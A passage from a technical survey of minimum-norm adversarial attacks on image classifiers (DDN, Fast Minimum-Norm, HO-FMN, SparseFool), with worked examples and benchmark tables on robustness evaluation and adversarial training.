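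The third point is not adversarial, although its radius of 0.948 is slightly larger than the true minimum of 0.945. Adversarial points of that length exist, but only in a narrow range of directions that the attack has not reached yet. A failed test therefore rules out only one point on the sphere. DDN increases the radius after a failed test whether or not the sphere contains adversarial points, and the direction keeps improving in the meantime. The same thing happens in the fifth iteration, where the point misses the boundary by less than a thousandth.

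By the sixth iteration the direction is within a degree of the right one, and the radius starts to alternate. Rony and colleagues describe this stage in general. Where the sphere touches the boundary, the gradient and the perturbation point the same way, so further steps change only the length. One increase followed by one decrease multiplies the radius by

(1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ²,

or 0.9975 for γ = 0.05. The radius therefore swings by about 5% from one iteration to the next, but drifts down by only a quarter of a percent every two iterations. This slow drift is what makes the search fine enough to be useful. In the example, the successful radii fall from 0.993 to 0.990, then 0.988, and so on, until iteration 44 finds an adversarial point at a distance of 0.946. A binary search over the same interval would get that close in about six steps, but only if the direction had already settled.

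### Choosing γ and the step size

The value of γ comes from the way computers store images. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one pixel by one level, which gives a perturbation of length 1/255. Since DDN rounds to the nearest level, the radius has to be able to fall below 1.5/255. Starting from a radius of 1 and shrinking it K times, this requires

(1 − γ)^K < 1.5/255.

For K = 100, this gives γ ≈ 0.05. For K = 1,000, a γ of about 0.005 would be enough and could let the radius settle much more precisely, but Rony and colleagues used 0.05 in every run.

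The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 along half a cosine wave, changing most slowly at the start and end of the run. Large early steps turn the perturbation quickly towards a promising direction. At a radius of 1, the last step can turn it by at most about half a degree. The schedule does not depend on the radius. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where a typical perturbation has length 0.13, the step is longer than the perturbation for the first three quarters of the run, so the latest gradient mostly determines each new direction.

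Rounding in every iteration greatly affects the result on large images. A perturbation of length 0.38 spread evenly over a 299 × 299 colour photograph changes each value by less than a fifth of a level, so rounding would erase it. An attack that rounds in every iteration can compensate for the rounding in later ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own attack on ImageNet for 100 iterations, the mean distance was 0.32 with rounding in every iteration and 1.43 with rounding only at the end.

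### Untargeted and targeted experiments

Rony and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They ran Carlini–Wagner with nine values of the constant and up to 10,000 iterations for each. They used the DeepFool implementation in Foolbox, a Python library of attacks. The means cover only successful attacks, while the medians count each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image. Times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card.

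| Dataset and attack | Success (%) | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 75.4 | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST, DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, DDN, 1,000 steps | 100 | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
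| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99.7 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10, DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN, 1,000 steps | 100 | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 48 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 98.5 | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet, DDN, 100 steps | 99.6 | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet, DDN, 1,000 steps | 100 | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

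On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN came within 5% of Carlini–Wagner's mean perturbation norm with about one five-hundredth as many gradient computations. On the other two datasets, DDN found smaller perturbations, also with far fewer gradient computations. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 reduced DDN's mean norms by only 1% to 6%.

The comparison with DeepFool on ImageNet is closer. DDN has the smaller mean from 300 steps upwards, but DeepFool has a clearly smaller median, and a minority of long perturbations raised its mean. DeepFool also failed to find adversarial examples for 1.5% of the images. Rounding may explain part of DDN's larger median, since it most affects short perturbations on large images.

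A short run worsens Carlini–Wagner's results much more than DDN's. With 100 iterations and a single constant, Carlini–Wagner's mean perturbation norm on ImageNet was 0.99, more than twice DDN's, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned its learning rate and constant for each dataset. DDN used the same settings on every dataset.

The targeted attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and at 100 random classes per image on ImageNet. The paper reports the average over all targets and the result for the hardest target of each image. On MNIST, the average perturbation norm was 1.98 for 100 steps of DDN and 1.95 for Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.29 and 0.28, and Carlini–Wagner still found slightly smaller perturbations when DDN ran for 1,000 steps.

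On ImageNet, 100 steps of DDN gave a mean norm of 1.71 on the hardest targets, against 2.22 for Carlini–Wagner. Averaged over all targets, DDN was slightly worse, at 1.03 against 0.96, and its mean fell to 0.90 only with 300 steps. Rony and colleagues' claim that 100 steps of DDN are superior to Carlini–Wagner is therefore true only of the hardest targets. The Carlini–Wagner numbers come from that attack's original paper, so the two attacks were run on different sets of images.

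A short penalty-based run can also be unreliable on the hardest targets. With 100 iterations and a single penalty constant, the Carlini–Wagner attack reached the hardest class for only 31.7% of MNIST images, while DDN reached it for all of them. DDN also won the untargeted track of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Competitors could not see the weights of the networks they attacked, so their perturbations had to carry over from other networks.

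### Adversarial training with DDN

Carlini–Wagner is far too slow to produce fresh adversarial examples for every training batch, but DDN with 100 iterations is fast enough. Rony and colleagues train on the closest adversarial example that DDN finds, rather than on the input with the highest loss inside a fixed ball, as Mądry and colleagues do. This should push the nearby part of the decision boundary outwards. If the perturbation exceeds a maximum norm, they shrink it to that maximum, which was 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained on ordinary images for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for only 30 more.

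They tested the networks with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000 steps of DDN, and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. The resulting robust accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training | MNIST, budget 1.5 | MNIST, budget 2 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.5 | CIFAR-10, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.8 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 67.3 | 38.6 | 56.1 | 24.4 |
| DDN | 87.2 | 74.8 | 67.6 | 39.9 |

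The DDN-trained networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, with 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

These gains don't show that the closest adversarial example is a better training example than the worst one in a ball, because the networks from Mądry and colleagues were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations but tested against ℓ2 ones. A fair test would have compared DDN training with PGD training in the same norm. Rony and colleagues also concede that their method lacks the theoretical justification of PGD training, although in practice PGD only approximates the maximum that the theory requires.

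The measured robustness has held up well. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, AutoAttack later lowered the DDN-trained network's accuracy to 66.4% at a budget of 0.5, about one percentage point below the original figure. Many defences of that period lost far more. The network is still weak by current standards. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 20 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench that average 76.4% accuracy at the same budget.

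Training on DDN examples can make a network more robust even when the attack runs for only 20 iterations. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network on such examples, and the mean distance to the adversarial examples that DDN found with 100 iterations rose from 0.21 to 0.71.

The three-attack tests by Rony and colleagues also showed that DeepFool can badly overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a robust network. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, DeepFool's perturbations had a mean norm of 4.96, against 1.69 for the best of the three attacks. On the DDN-trained network, the means were 3.94 and 2.45. An evaluator using only DeepFool would therefore have wrongly ranked the Mądry network as more robust. DDN came much closer to the best result on that network, with a mean of 1.84, but even with 1,000 steps it missed some of the short perturbations that another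 attack found.

### What the rule gives up

DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. Multiplying every component by the same factor gives the nearest point on an ℓ2 sphere, but not on an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ sphere. The rescaled gradient is also the steepest direction only when the step is measured in the ℓ2 norm. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack extends the idea to other norms.

The user also has to choose a starting radius, which limits the result of a short run. Ignoring clipping and rounding, DDN can only reach radii between about 0.40 and 2.65 after 20 iterations from a radius of 1. This probably explains most of the poor results that Zhang and colleagues obtained with 20 iterations. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance was 0.63 after 20 iterations and 0.21 after 100, and the second figure is well below the range that 20 iterations can reach. On MNIST, 20 iterations fooled the network on only 82% of images, and fooled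 a DDN-trained network, whose boundary is farther away, on just 29%. With 100 iterations, DDN succeeded on every image for both MNIST networks.

Foolbox still uses the original defaults of 100 steps, an initial radius of 1 and γ = 0.05, which don't suit every problem equally well. In *AEGIS* (2025), which perturbs 3D facial avatars to protect people's privacy, DDN found perturbations with an average norm of 5.7. To reach that norm from 1, the radius has to grow for 36 consecutive steps, more than a third of a default run.

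A fixed γ is a compromise between covering distance early on and settling precisely later. *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu and Cao, 2021) changes γ during the run. If the last two points were both adversarial or both correctly classified, the boundary is probably still some way off, so γ grows. If they differ, the attack has just crossed the boundary, so γ shrinks. This version matched or beat DDN with up to 30% fewer iterations, and adversarial training with it took about 20% less time.

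Zhang and colleagues attribute DDN's slow convergence near the end of the run to its oscillation across the boundary. Their attack, boundary projection, first steps along the gradient until the network misclassifies the input. It then moves closer to the original input within the hyperplane where the linearised loss is constant. In the example, a move from (0.742, 0.742) that shortens the perturbation by 5% leads to (0.591, 0.803) and changes the margin only from −0.036 to −0.040. If a move crosses back into the correctly classified region, the attack lengthens the perturbation along the gradient. The changes in length shrink steadily over the run, whereas DDN's stay at 5%.

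On ImageNet this made a large difference in short runs. Boundary projection reached a mean distance of 0.35 after 20 iterations, compared with 1.18 for DDN, and 0.28 after 100 iterations, compared with 0.43. On CIFAR-10, however, DDN did better with 100 iterations. Its mean distance was 0.21 over all images, while boundary projection's was 0.30 and it failed on 3% of them. Oscillation therefore hurts DDN, but removing it doesn't always give a better attack.

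DDN also has no proof that it converges to the smallest perturbation. The factor 1 − γ² describes the radius once the direction has settled, and the direction can settle wherever the sphere touches the boundary from inside, such as at the example's local minimum at a distance of 1.88. The original algorithm always starts from δ = 0 and makes no random choices, so rerunning it with the same settings gives the same perturbation.

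## The Fast Minimum-Norm attack: an adaptive radius for four norms

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) adapts DDN's rule, which shrinks the radius after a misclassification and grows it after a correct classification, to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Pintor and colleagues made two main changes. They estimate the first radius from the distance to the linearised boundary, so the user doesn't have to guess it, and they let the perturbation lie anywhere inside the ball. FMN was clearly better than earlier attacks in ℓ1 and roughly as good in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its results depend more on the step size and the loss than was apparent from the first experiments.

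### One iteration

FMN starts from δ = 0. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward and backward on x + δ to obtain the margin m and its gradient g.
2. Update the radius. If the attack has found no adversarial example yet, set the radius to ‖δ‖p + m / ‖g‖q. If it has found one but the current point is correctly classified, multiply the radius by 1 + γ. If the current point is adversarial, store δ if it is the shortest so far, then multiply the radius by 1 − γ, or reduce it to the norm of the shortest adversarial perturbation if that is smaller.
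3. Add −α g / ‖g‖₂ to δ, which lowers the margin.
4. Project δ onto the ball with the new radius.
5. Clip x + δ to the box.

Both γ and the step size α fall along half a cosine wave. For γ, the value in iteration k of K is

γₖ = γ_K + ½ (γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(kπ/K)),

with γ₀ = 0.05 or 0.3 and γ_K = 0.0001 in the original experiments.

FMN thus combines the two kinds of projection. The term m / ‖g‖q is the distance from the current point to the linearised boundary, which DeepFool uses as its step length. By the triangle inequality, this boundary is at most ‖δ‖p + m / ‖g‖q away from the original input, so a ball of that radius around the input always reaches it. But FMN uses the linearised boundary only to compute a distance and never moves to the nearest point on it. Instead, it moves by projected gradient descent on the margin, with a ball that changes size.

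### The attack on the two-dimensional example

We hold the step size at 1, use the ℓ2 norm, and let γ fall from 0.05 to 0.0001 over a run of 20 iterations. The first six are:

| Iteration | Change of radius | Radius | New point | Margin | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distance estimate | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.086 | no |
| 2 | distance estimate | 1.033 | (0.574, 0.859) | −0.170 | yes |
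| 3 | −4.7% | 0.984 | (0.448, 0.876) | −0.092 | yes |
| 4 | −4.5% | 0.940 | (0.375, 0.862) | 0.021 | no |
| 5 | +4.3% | 0.980 | (0.363, 0.910) | −0.101 | yes |
| 6 | −4.0% | 0.941 | (0.332, 0.880) | 0.013 | no |

The first radius, 1.414, is the length of DeepFool's first step. FMN's step has length 1, so the new point lies well inside the ball and the projection does not change it. DDN would have scaled the perturbation to the full radius, reaching (1, 1), where DeepFool stops. FMN instead makes a new estimate from (0.707, 0.707), where the boundary is about 0.033 away, so the radius falls to 1.033 before the attack has found any adversarial example. The second point is adversarial.

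From then on, FMN behaves much like DDN, except that its changes to the radius get smaller. In its tenth iteration, FMN finds an adversarial point at a distance of 0.946, which DDN reached only in iteration 44. This is partly luck, because the tenth radius fell just above the true minimum of 0.945.

### What changed from DDN

The most important difference is the projection into the ball. DDN's rescaling suits only the ℓ2 norm. It cannot reduce the ℓ0 norm, because it does not change how many components are non-zero. For the ℓ1 norm, it makes the attack converge to the wrong point. In the example, the direction settles where the perturbation is parallel to the gradient, which happens at the ℓ2 solution (0.320, 0.889). That perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 1.209, but the true ℓ1 minimum is 1.

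With FMN's ℓ1 projection and the same step size and schedule as before, the first four radii are 2, 1.450, 1.381 and 1.319. The fourth projection sets u to zero, which gives the perturbation (0, 1.319). Its first coordinate now matches the true solution (0, 1), so only the radius still has to decrease.

Keeping the perturbation inside the ball also makes the distance estimate safe to use. The estimate, m / ‖g‖q, can be very large where the margin is nearly flat. Forcing the perturbation onto the ball's surface would then move it far past the boundary, whereas in FMN too large a radius only leaves the gradient step unrestricted.

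FMN also replaces DDN's cross-entropy loss with the margin, whose gradient does not vanish just because the network is confident. FMN estimates its own radius, so a short run does not depend on a well-chosen initial value.

FMN decays γ so that the search settles. Its last changes to the radius are about 0.01%, compared with 5% in DDN.

The last difference is that FMN can optionally start from an input that the network already assigns to another class. A ten-step binary search then looks for the smallest ball around the original input onto which this starting point can be projected and still be adversarial. In ℓ2 the search follows the straight line to the original input, but in the other norms it doesn't. Suppose the start in the example is (0.5, 2) and the norm is ℓ∞. Shrinking the ball first lowers v and leaves u at 0.5, so the search reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.823). The straight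 line crosses the boundary at (0.230, 0.921), which is farther from the original input in ℓ∞.

Like DDN, FMN rescales the gradient by its ℓ2 norm (step 3). FMN does this whatever norm it minimises, which suits the other norms less well. A step of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, against 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms. With steps this large, most components of the perturbation exceed the radius in size and the projection clips them to plus or minus that radius, which puts the perturbation close to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball.

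### How Pintor and colleagues tested it

The main experiments used seven networks and 1,000 test images for each. Four of the networks classify MNIST digits. One had ordinary training, one was trained by Mądry and colleagues against ℓ∞ perturbations, one was trained on DDN examples, and one was trained for provable robustness with interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes the range of outputs that a range of pixel values can produce. ALMA and SDF were also tested on the IBP network. The other three networks classify CIFAR-10 images. Mądry and colleagues trained one against ℓ∞ perturbations, Carmon and colleagues trained another against ℓ∞ perturbations using extra unlabelled images, and the third was trained on DDN examples.

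Every attack ran for at least 1,000 forward passes. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes as queries, so their query counts leave out the backward passes. They tuned the attacks in two ways. In sample-level tuning, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the shortest perturbation for that image. FMN had 12 runs, one for every combination of two values of γ₀, three initial step sizes and two starting points. In dataset-level tuning, they used one setting for all the images. Sample-level tuning shows what an attack can achieve if computation hardly matters, while dataset-level tuning is closer to how people use attacks.

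They summarise each attack in a query–distortion curve, which plots the median perturbation norm against the number of queries used so far. An image that the network misclassifies anyway counts as 0 and a failed attack as infinity. With sample-level tuning, the curves ended at these medians for untargeted attacks:

| Norm and attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Mądry | MNIST, DDN-trained | MNIST, IBP | CIFAR-10, Mądry | CIFAR-10, Carmon | CIFAR-10, DDN-trained |
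|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, FMN | 7 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| ℓ0, Brendel–Bethge | 7 | 8 | 15 | 94 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ1, FMN | 5.57 | 2.95 | 12.04 | 1.96 | 3.04 | 3.43 | 8.26 |
| ℓ1, Brendel–Bethge | 6.26 | 5.81 | 13.16 | 5.44 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 8.62 |
| ℓ1, FAB | 6.60 | 3.08 | 14.23 | 109.4 | 4.79 | 5.17 | 8.79 |
| ℓ2, FMN | 1.41 | 1.23 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| ℓ2, DDN | 1.46 | 1.71 | 2.56 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
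| ℓ2, Brendel–Bethge | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.61 | 1.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ℓ2, FAB | 1.45 | 1.36 | 2.62 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ℓ2, Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 | 4.22 | 2.78 | – | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞, FMN | 0.134 | 0.339 | 0.226 | 0.404 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| ℓ∞, Brendel–Bethge | 0.138 | 0.330 | 0.227 | 0.402 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| ℓ∞, FAB | 0.138 | 0.337 | 0.233 | 0.421 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.025 |

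FMN's advantage is clearest in ℓ1, where it had the smallest median on all seven networks. In ℓ2 it was best or tied on six, mostly by a few percent. The exception was the IBP-trained network, where DDN's median was 0.79 and FMN's was 0.94. In ℓ∞, Brendel–Bethge did slightly better than FMN on the Mądry and IBP-trained MNIST networks. Its lead on the Mądry network was larger for targeted attacks, where its median was 0.355 and FMN's was 0.389. Pintor and colleagues suspect that these robust networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which would hamper FMN's first steps.

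FMN and Brendel–Bethge have similar ℓ0 results on six of the seven networks. On the seventh, which was trained with IBP, FMN needed to change only five pixels to fool the network on half of the images, while Brendel–Bethge needed 94. The network had been trained to withstand small changes across the whole image but had little protection against large changes to a few pixels, and an evaluator relying on Brendel–Bethge would have missed this.

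Some differences between attacks arise because they end up in different wrong classes. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, most attacks moved towards "airplane", while FMN reached "dog" with a much smaller perturbation. An attack that starts towards a more distant class may never get back to the nearer one.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Dataset-level tuning worsened FMN's results less than Brendel–Bethge's in the sparse norms. On the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network, FMN's median ℓ1 norm rose from 8.26 to 9.52, while Brendel–Bethge's rose from 8.62 to 17.13. On the Mądry MNIST network, FMN's median number of changed pixels rose from 9 to 33, while Brendel–Bethge's rose from 8 to 152.

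Pintor and colleagues conclude that FMN is more robust to the choice of settings than the other attacks. In ℓ2 the comparison with DDN doesn't support this:

| ℓ2 attack and tuning | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Mądry | MNIST, DDN-trained | MNIST, IBP | CIFAR-10, Mądry | CIFAR-10, Carmon | CIFAR-10, DDN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN, per image | 1.41 | 1.23 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
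| FMN, per dataset | 1.61 | 1.42 | 2.61 | 1.56 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DDN, per image | 1.46 | 1.71 | 2.56 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| DDN, per dataset | 1.47 | 2.01 | 2.62 | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

DDN's performance dropped less than FMN's on five of the seven networks when each attack used one setting for all images. Under that condition, each attack was ahead on three networks and they tied on the seventh. FMN's ℓ2 lead in the sample-level results is therefore partly due to the 12 runs per image. An evaluator who plans a single ℓ2 run has little reason to prefer FMN to DDN.

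### Time and convergence

FMN's iterations are fast because projecting onto a ball takes little computation. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, a forward pass and its associated computation took 25 milliseconds in FMN, 61 in Brendel–Bethge and 85 in FAB. FAB took about the same time in every norm, presumably because it needs a gradient for each of the ten classes. In ℓ2, FMN was about as fast as most competitors, at 24.9 milliseconds, compared with 24.1 for DDN, 25.9 for Carlini–Wagner and 26.6 for Brendel–Bethge.

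Convergence speed is the number of forward passes an attack needs to come within 10% of its own final median. On the same network, FMN needed 48 in ℓ1, against 124 for FAB and 674 for Brendel–Bethge. In ℓ2, FMN needed 28 and DDN 13, and DDN was faster on five of the seven networks. FMN was slowest on the IBP-trained network, where it took 631 forward passes in ℓ1. Because each attack is measured against its own result, a low number can also mean that an attack quickly reached a poor perturbation and stayed there.

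On ImageNet, Pintor and colleagues compared the Fast Minimum-Norm attack with PGD at budgets set in advance. They attacked two ordinary networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16, with 1,000 queries per image, and chose each attack's step size using 20 validation images. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Norm and budget | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, FMN | VGG16, PGD | VGG16, FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
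| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 39.8 |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0 | 55.2 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

FMN matched or beat PGD at finding adversarial examples within a fixed budget, the problem PGD is designed for, even though FMN does not optimize for a particular budget. But the test is narrow. The ℓ∞ budget is about a tenth of one brightness level, so these networks were very fragile, and plain PGD with a fixed step is not the strongest fixed-budget attack.

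The DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network had 65.5% robust accuracy against FMN at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, slightly lower than against AutoAttack on the full test set. The difference may be due to which 1,000 images were used to test FMN.

### Tuning the attack to the network

Pintor and colleagues expected known improvements to PGD, such as momentum, to help FMN too. They also argued that users could adapt FMN to new defences as easily as PGD, because its perturbation step is ordinary gradient descent on a replaceable loss.

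In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) tuned the ℓ∞ attack on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, keeping the radius rule fixed and varying the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule. The loss mattered far more than the optimiser or the schedule. At a budget of 8/255, average robust accuracy was between 64% and 68% with the margin loss and between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy, depending on the optimiser and schedule. These figures come from a tuning set of at most 100 images, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Someone using cross-entropy would have judged all nine networks far more robust than they were.

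A fuller version, *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025; first a preprint in 2024), rebuilt the attack from interchangeable parts and automated the search for the best combination. It considered three losses: the margin, cross-entropy, and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which is the scaled margin that ALMA also uses. The optimiser could be gradient descent with either of two schedules, or Adam or its variant AdaMax with no schedule. This makes 12 configurations, each with its own step size and other settings to tune.

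For every network and configuration, HO-FMN searches in three stages:

1. Run FMN with eight quasi-random settings and record the median perturbation norm for each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings, with a measure of its own uncertainty.
3. Run FMN with the setting that promises the largest improvement, add the result to the data, and refit the model. Repeat until there have been 32 runs in total.

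Mura and colleagues also changed the attack itself. In ℓ∞, the optimiser now receives the sign of the gradient, as in PGD, so a given step size has the same effect on large and small images. They removed the distance estimate because it needs the margin's gradient, which would require an extra backward pass whenever the attack uses another loss. The radius is now infinite until the first misclassification.

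In preliminary tests, the distance estimate made the first steps more efficient but hardly changed the final result. Without it, a short run in the two-dimensional example would use many of its steps to shrink the radius. With a step size of 1 and no limit on the radius, the second point is (1.09, 1.63), at a distance of 1.96 instead of 1.033. The radius would then have to shrink by 5% fourteen times to reach 0.957.

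### What the defaults miss

Mura and colleagues tested the tuned attack on nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, with 1,000 images per network that they had not used for tuning. As a baseline, they ran the original FMN with its margin loss, cosine schedule and a step size of 1. They also ran APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, with two losses. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent, at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

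| Attack | CIFAR-10, nine networks | ImageNet, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| FMN, default settings | 68.1 | 61.7 |
| APGD, better of two losses | 65.7 | 60.2 |
| HO-FMN, top-ranked configuration | 65.5 | 59.5 |

The default settings overstated robust accuracy on every network, by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the top-ranked configuration. The nine CIFAR-10 networks rank in the same order under default FMN, tuned FMN and APGD. On this evidence, a default run may be enough to rank similar networks but not to state how robust they are.

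It is less clear that the tuned attack is stronger than APGD. Mura and colleagues report that it beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but that count uses the best of three configurations on the test images. The top-ranked configuration alone beat APGD on four networks, tied on one and lost on four. It also beat APGD on all three ImageNet networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

The baseline may be weaker than it needed to be. If it rescales the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, as the original attack does, a step size of 1 is a tenth of the smallest value Pintor and colleagues had tried for ℓ∞. The experiment also changed the loss, the step rule and the tuning at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed.

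In the search, gradient descent with the cosine schedule and the DLR loss ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks and among the top three on the others. This combination is almost the original FMN with a rescaled loss, so most users could adopt it and tune only its settings. Its best step size varied from 0.05 to 0.30 among those six networks. On two of the three ImageNet networks, the plain margin loss ranked first.

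Cross-entropy also did better than it had in 2023. On one CIFAR-10 network it came second, with a median norm less than half a percent above the best. Taking the sign of the gradient may explain the improvement, because it discards the gradient's size, which is where cross-entropy usually causes trouble. But the search method and the number of tuning images had also changed.

Tuning takes much longer than a single attack. One run of 200 steps on 128 images took 7.5 seconds and the 32 runs for one configuration took 263, so searching all 12 configurations would take about 53 minutes per network. Mura and colleagues compare this with the time needed to find minimum norms with APGD. On one batch of 128 images, five rounds of binary search over the budget took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a median norm of 0.054, while HO-FMN took about 5 seconds and reached 0.053. The difference in norm is smaller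 than the resolution of the binary search, so the gain is in time. However, the time for HO-FMN leaves out the tuning. At these speeds, HO-FMN would have to attack roughly 2,500 images to save as much time as tuning one configuration takes.

Scionis and colleagues combined FMN's radius rule directly with APGD in an attack called APGDmin, which brings back the distance estimate that HO-FMN dropped. APGDmin shrinks the radius towards the norm of the best perturbation so far after a success, and increases it after a failure. It also changes its step size in proportion to the radius, so the steps don't become too long as the ball shrinks. Their ensembles use APGDmin alongside FMN in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and without FMN in ℓ2.

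## Attacks that change few components

FMN uses the same method for the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms as for the others, changing only the projection. Minimizing either norm favors perturbations that leave most of the input unchanged, but both norms make projection harder. The ℓ0 ball is not convex, so projecting onto it can leave an attack stuck. The ℓ1 ball is convex but difficult to combine with the box constraint.

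### Where projection goes wrong

In two dimensions, the ℓ0 ball of radius 1 consists of the two coordinate axes. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, which changes both components. An attack that stays inside the ball can only move from one axis to the other by returning to the original point, which undoes all its changes.

Suppose the margin is again 2 − u − v − v², and both components must stay between 0 and 1. Changing v alone to 1 reaches the boundary, but changing u alone to 1 leaves a margin of 1. PGD with an ℓ0 radius of 1 and steps of length 0.5 first moves from (0, 0) to (0.35, 0.35), where the projection has to drop one of two equal components. If it keeps u, the next step moves from (0.35, 0) to (0.71, 0.35), and the projection sets v back to 0. The attack ends at (1, 0). Every step increases v, but because the projection resets it each time, v can replace u only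 if it becomes the larger component within a single step.

In ℓ1, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the box can miss the nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints. Suppose the original point is (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.3, and a gradient step has produced the perturbation (0.6, 0.3). The box allows the first component to increase by only 0.1. Ball projection subtracts 0.3 from each component, which gives (0.3, 0), and clipping turns this into (0.1, 0). The result uses a third of the budget and leaves the second component unchanged. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.2), which uses the whole budget. Clipping first and then projecting gives (0.05, 0.25), which isn't the nearest either.

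Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, show how to compute the joint projection exactly. For a perturbation v, it has the components

δᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · min(max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the room that the box leaves in the direction of vᵢ. If clipping alone brings the perturbation within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the absolute values add up to the budget, which is 0.1 in the example. Their sum falls in straight segments as λ grows, and the segments meet at the values |vᵢ| and |vᵢ| − rᵢ. Sorting these values is enough to find λ, so the joint projection takes O(d log d) time, like the plain ball projection.

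Croce and Hein also prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger ℓ1 norm than the joint projection, and under mild conditions gives a strictly smaller one. An attack that projects and then clips therefore has trouble reaching the outer parts of the allowed set. The effect is strongest in ℓ1 because the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 12, compared with 0.5 in ℓ2, so single components often reach the edge of the box.

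### SparseFool

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) avoids the ℓ0 ball altogether. It looks for the smallest ℓ1 step to a linearised boundary, which usually changes few components:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the classification changes.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at DeepFool's endpoint, and take the hyperplane through that endpoint perpendicular to the gradient.
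3. Move the current point onto the hyperplane with FAB's ℓ1 projection, which stays inside the box and changes the components with the largest absolute gradients first.
4. If the classifier still gives the original answer, return to step 1 from the new point.

A control parameter of at least 1 lengthens DeepFool's perturbation before step 2. This pushes the hyperplane further past the boundary, so the attack succeeds sooner but changes more components.

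In the two-dimensional example without a box, DeepFool ends at (1, 1), where the gradient is (−1, −3). The hyperplane is u + 3v = 4, and step 3 leads to (0, 1.33). SparseFool picks the right component but moves it a third too far because DeepFool's overshoot carries over.

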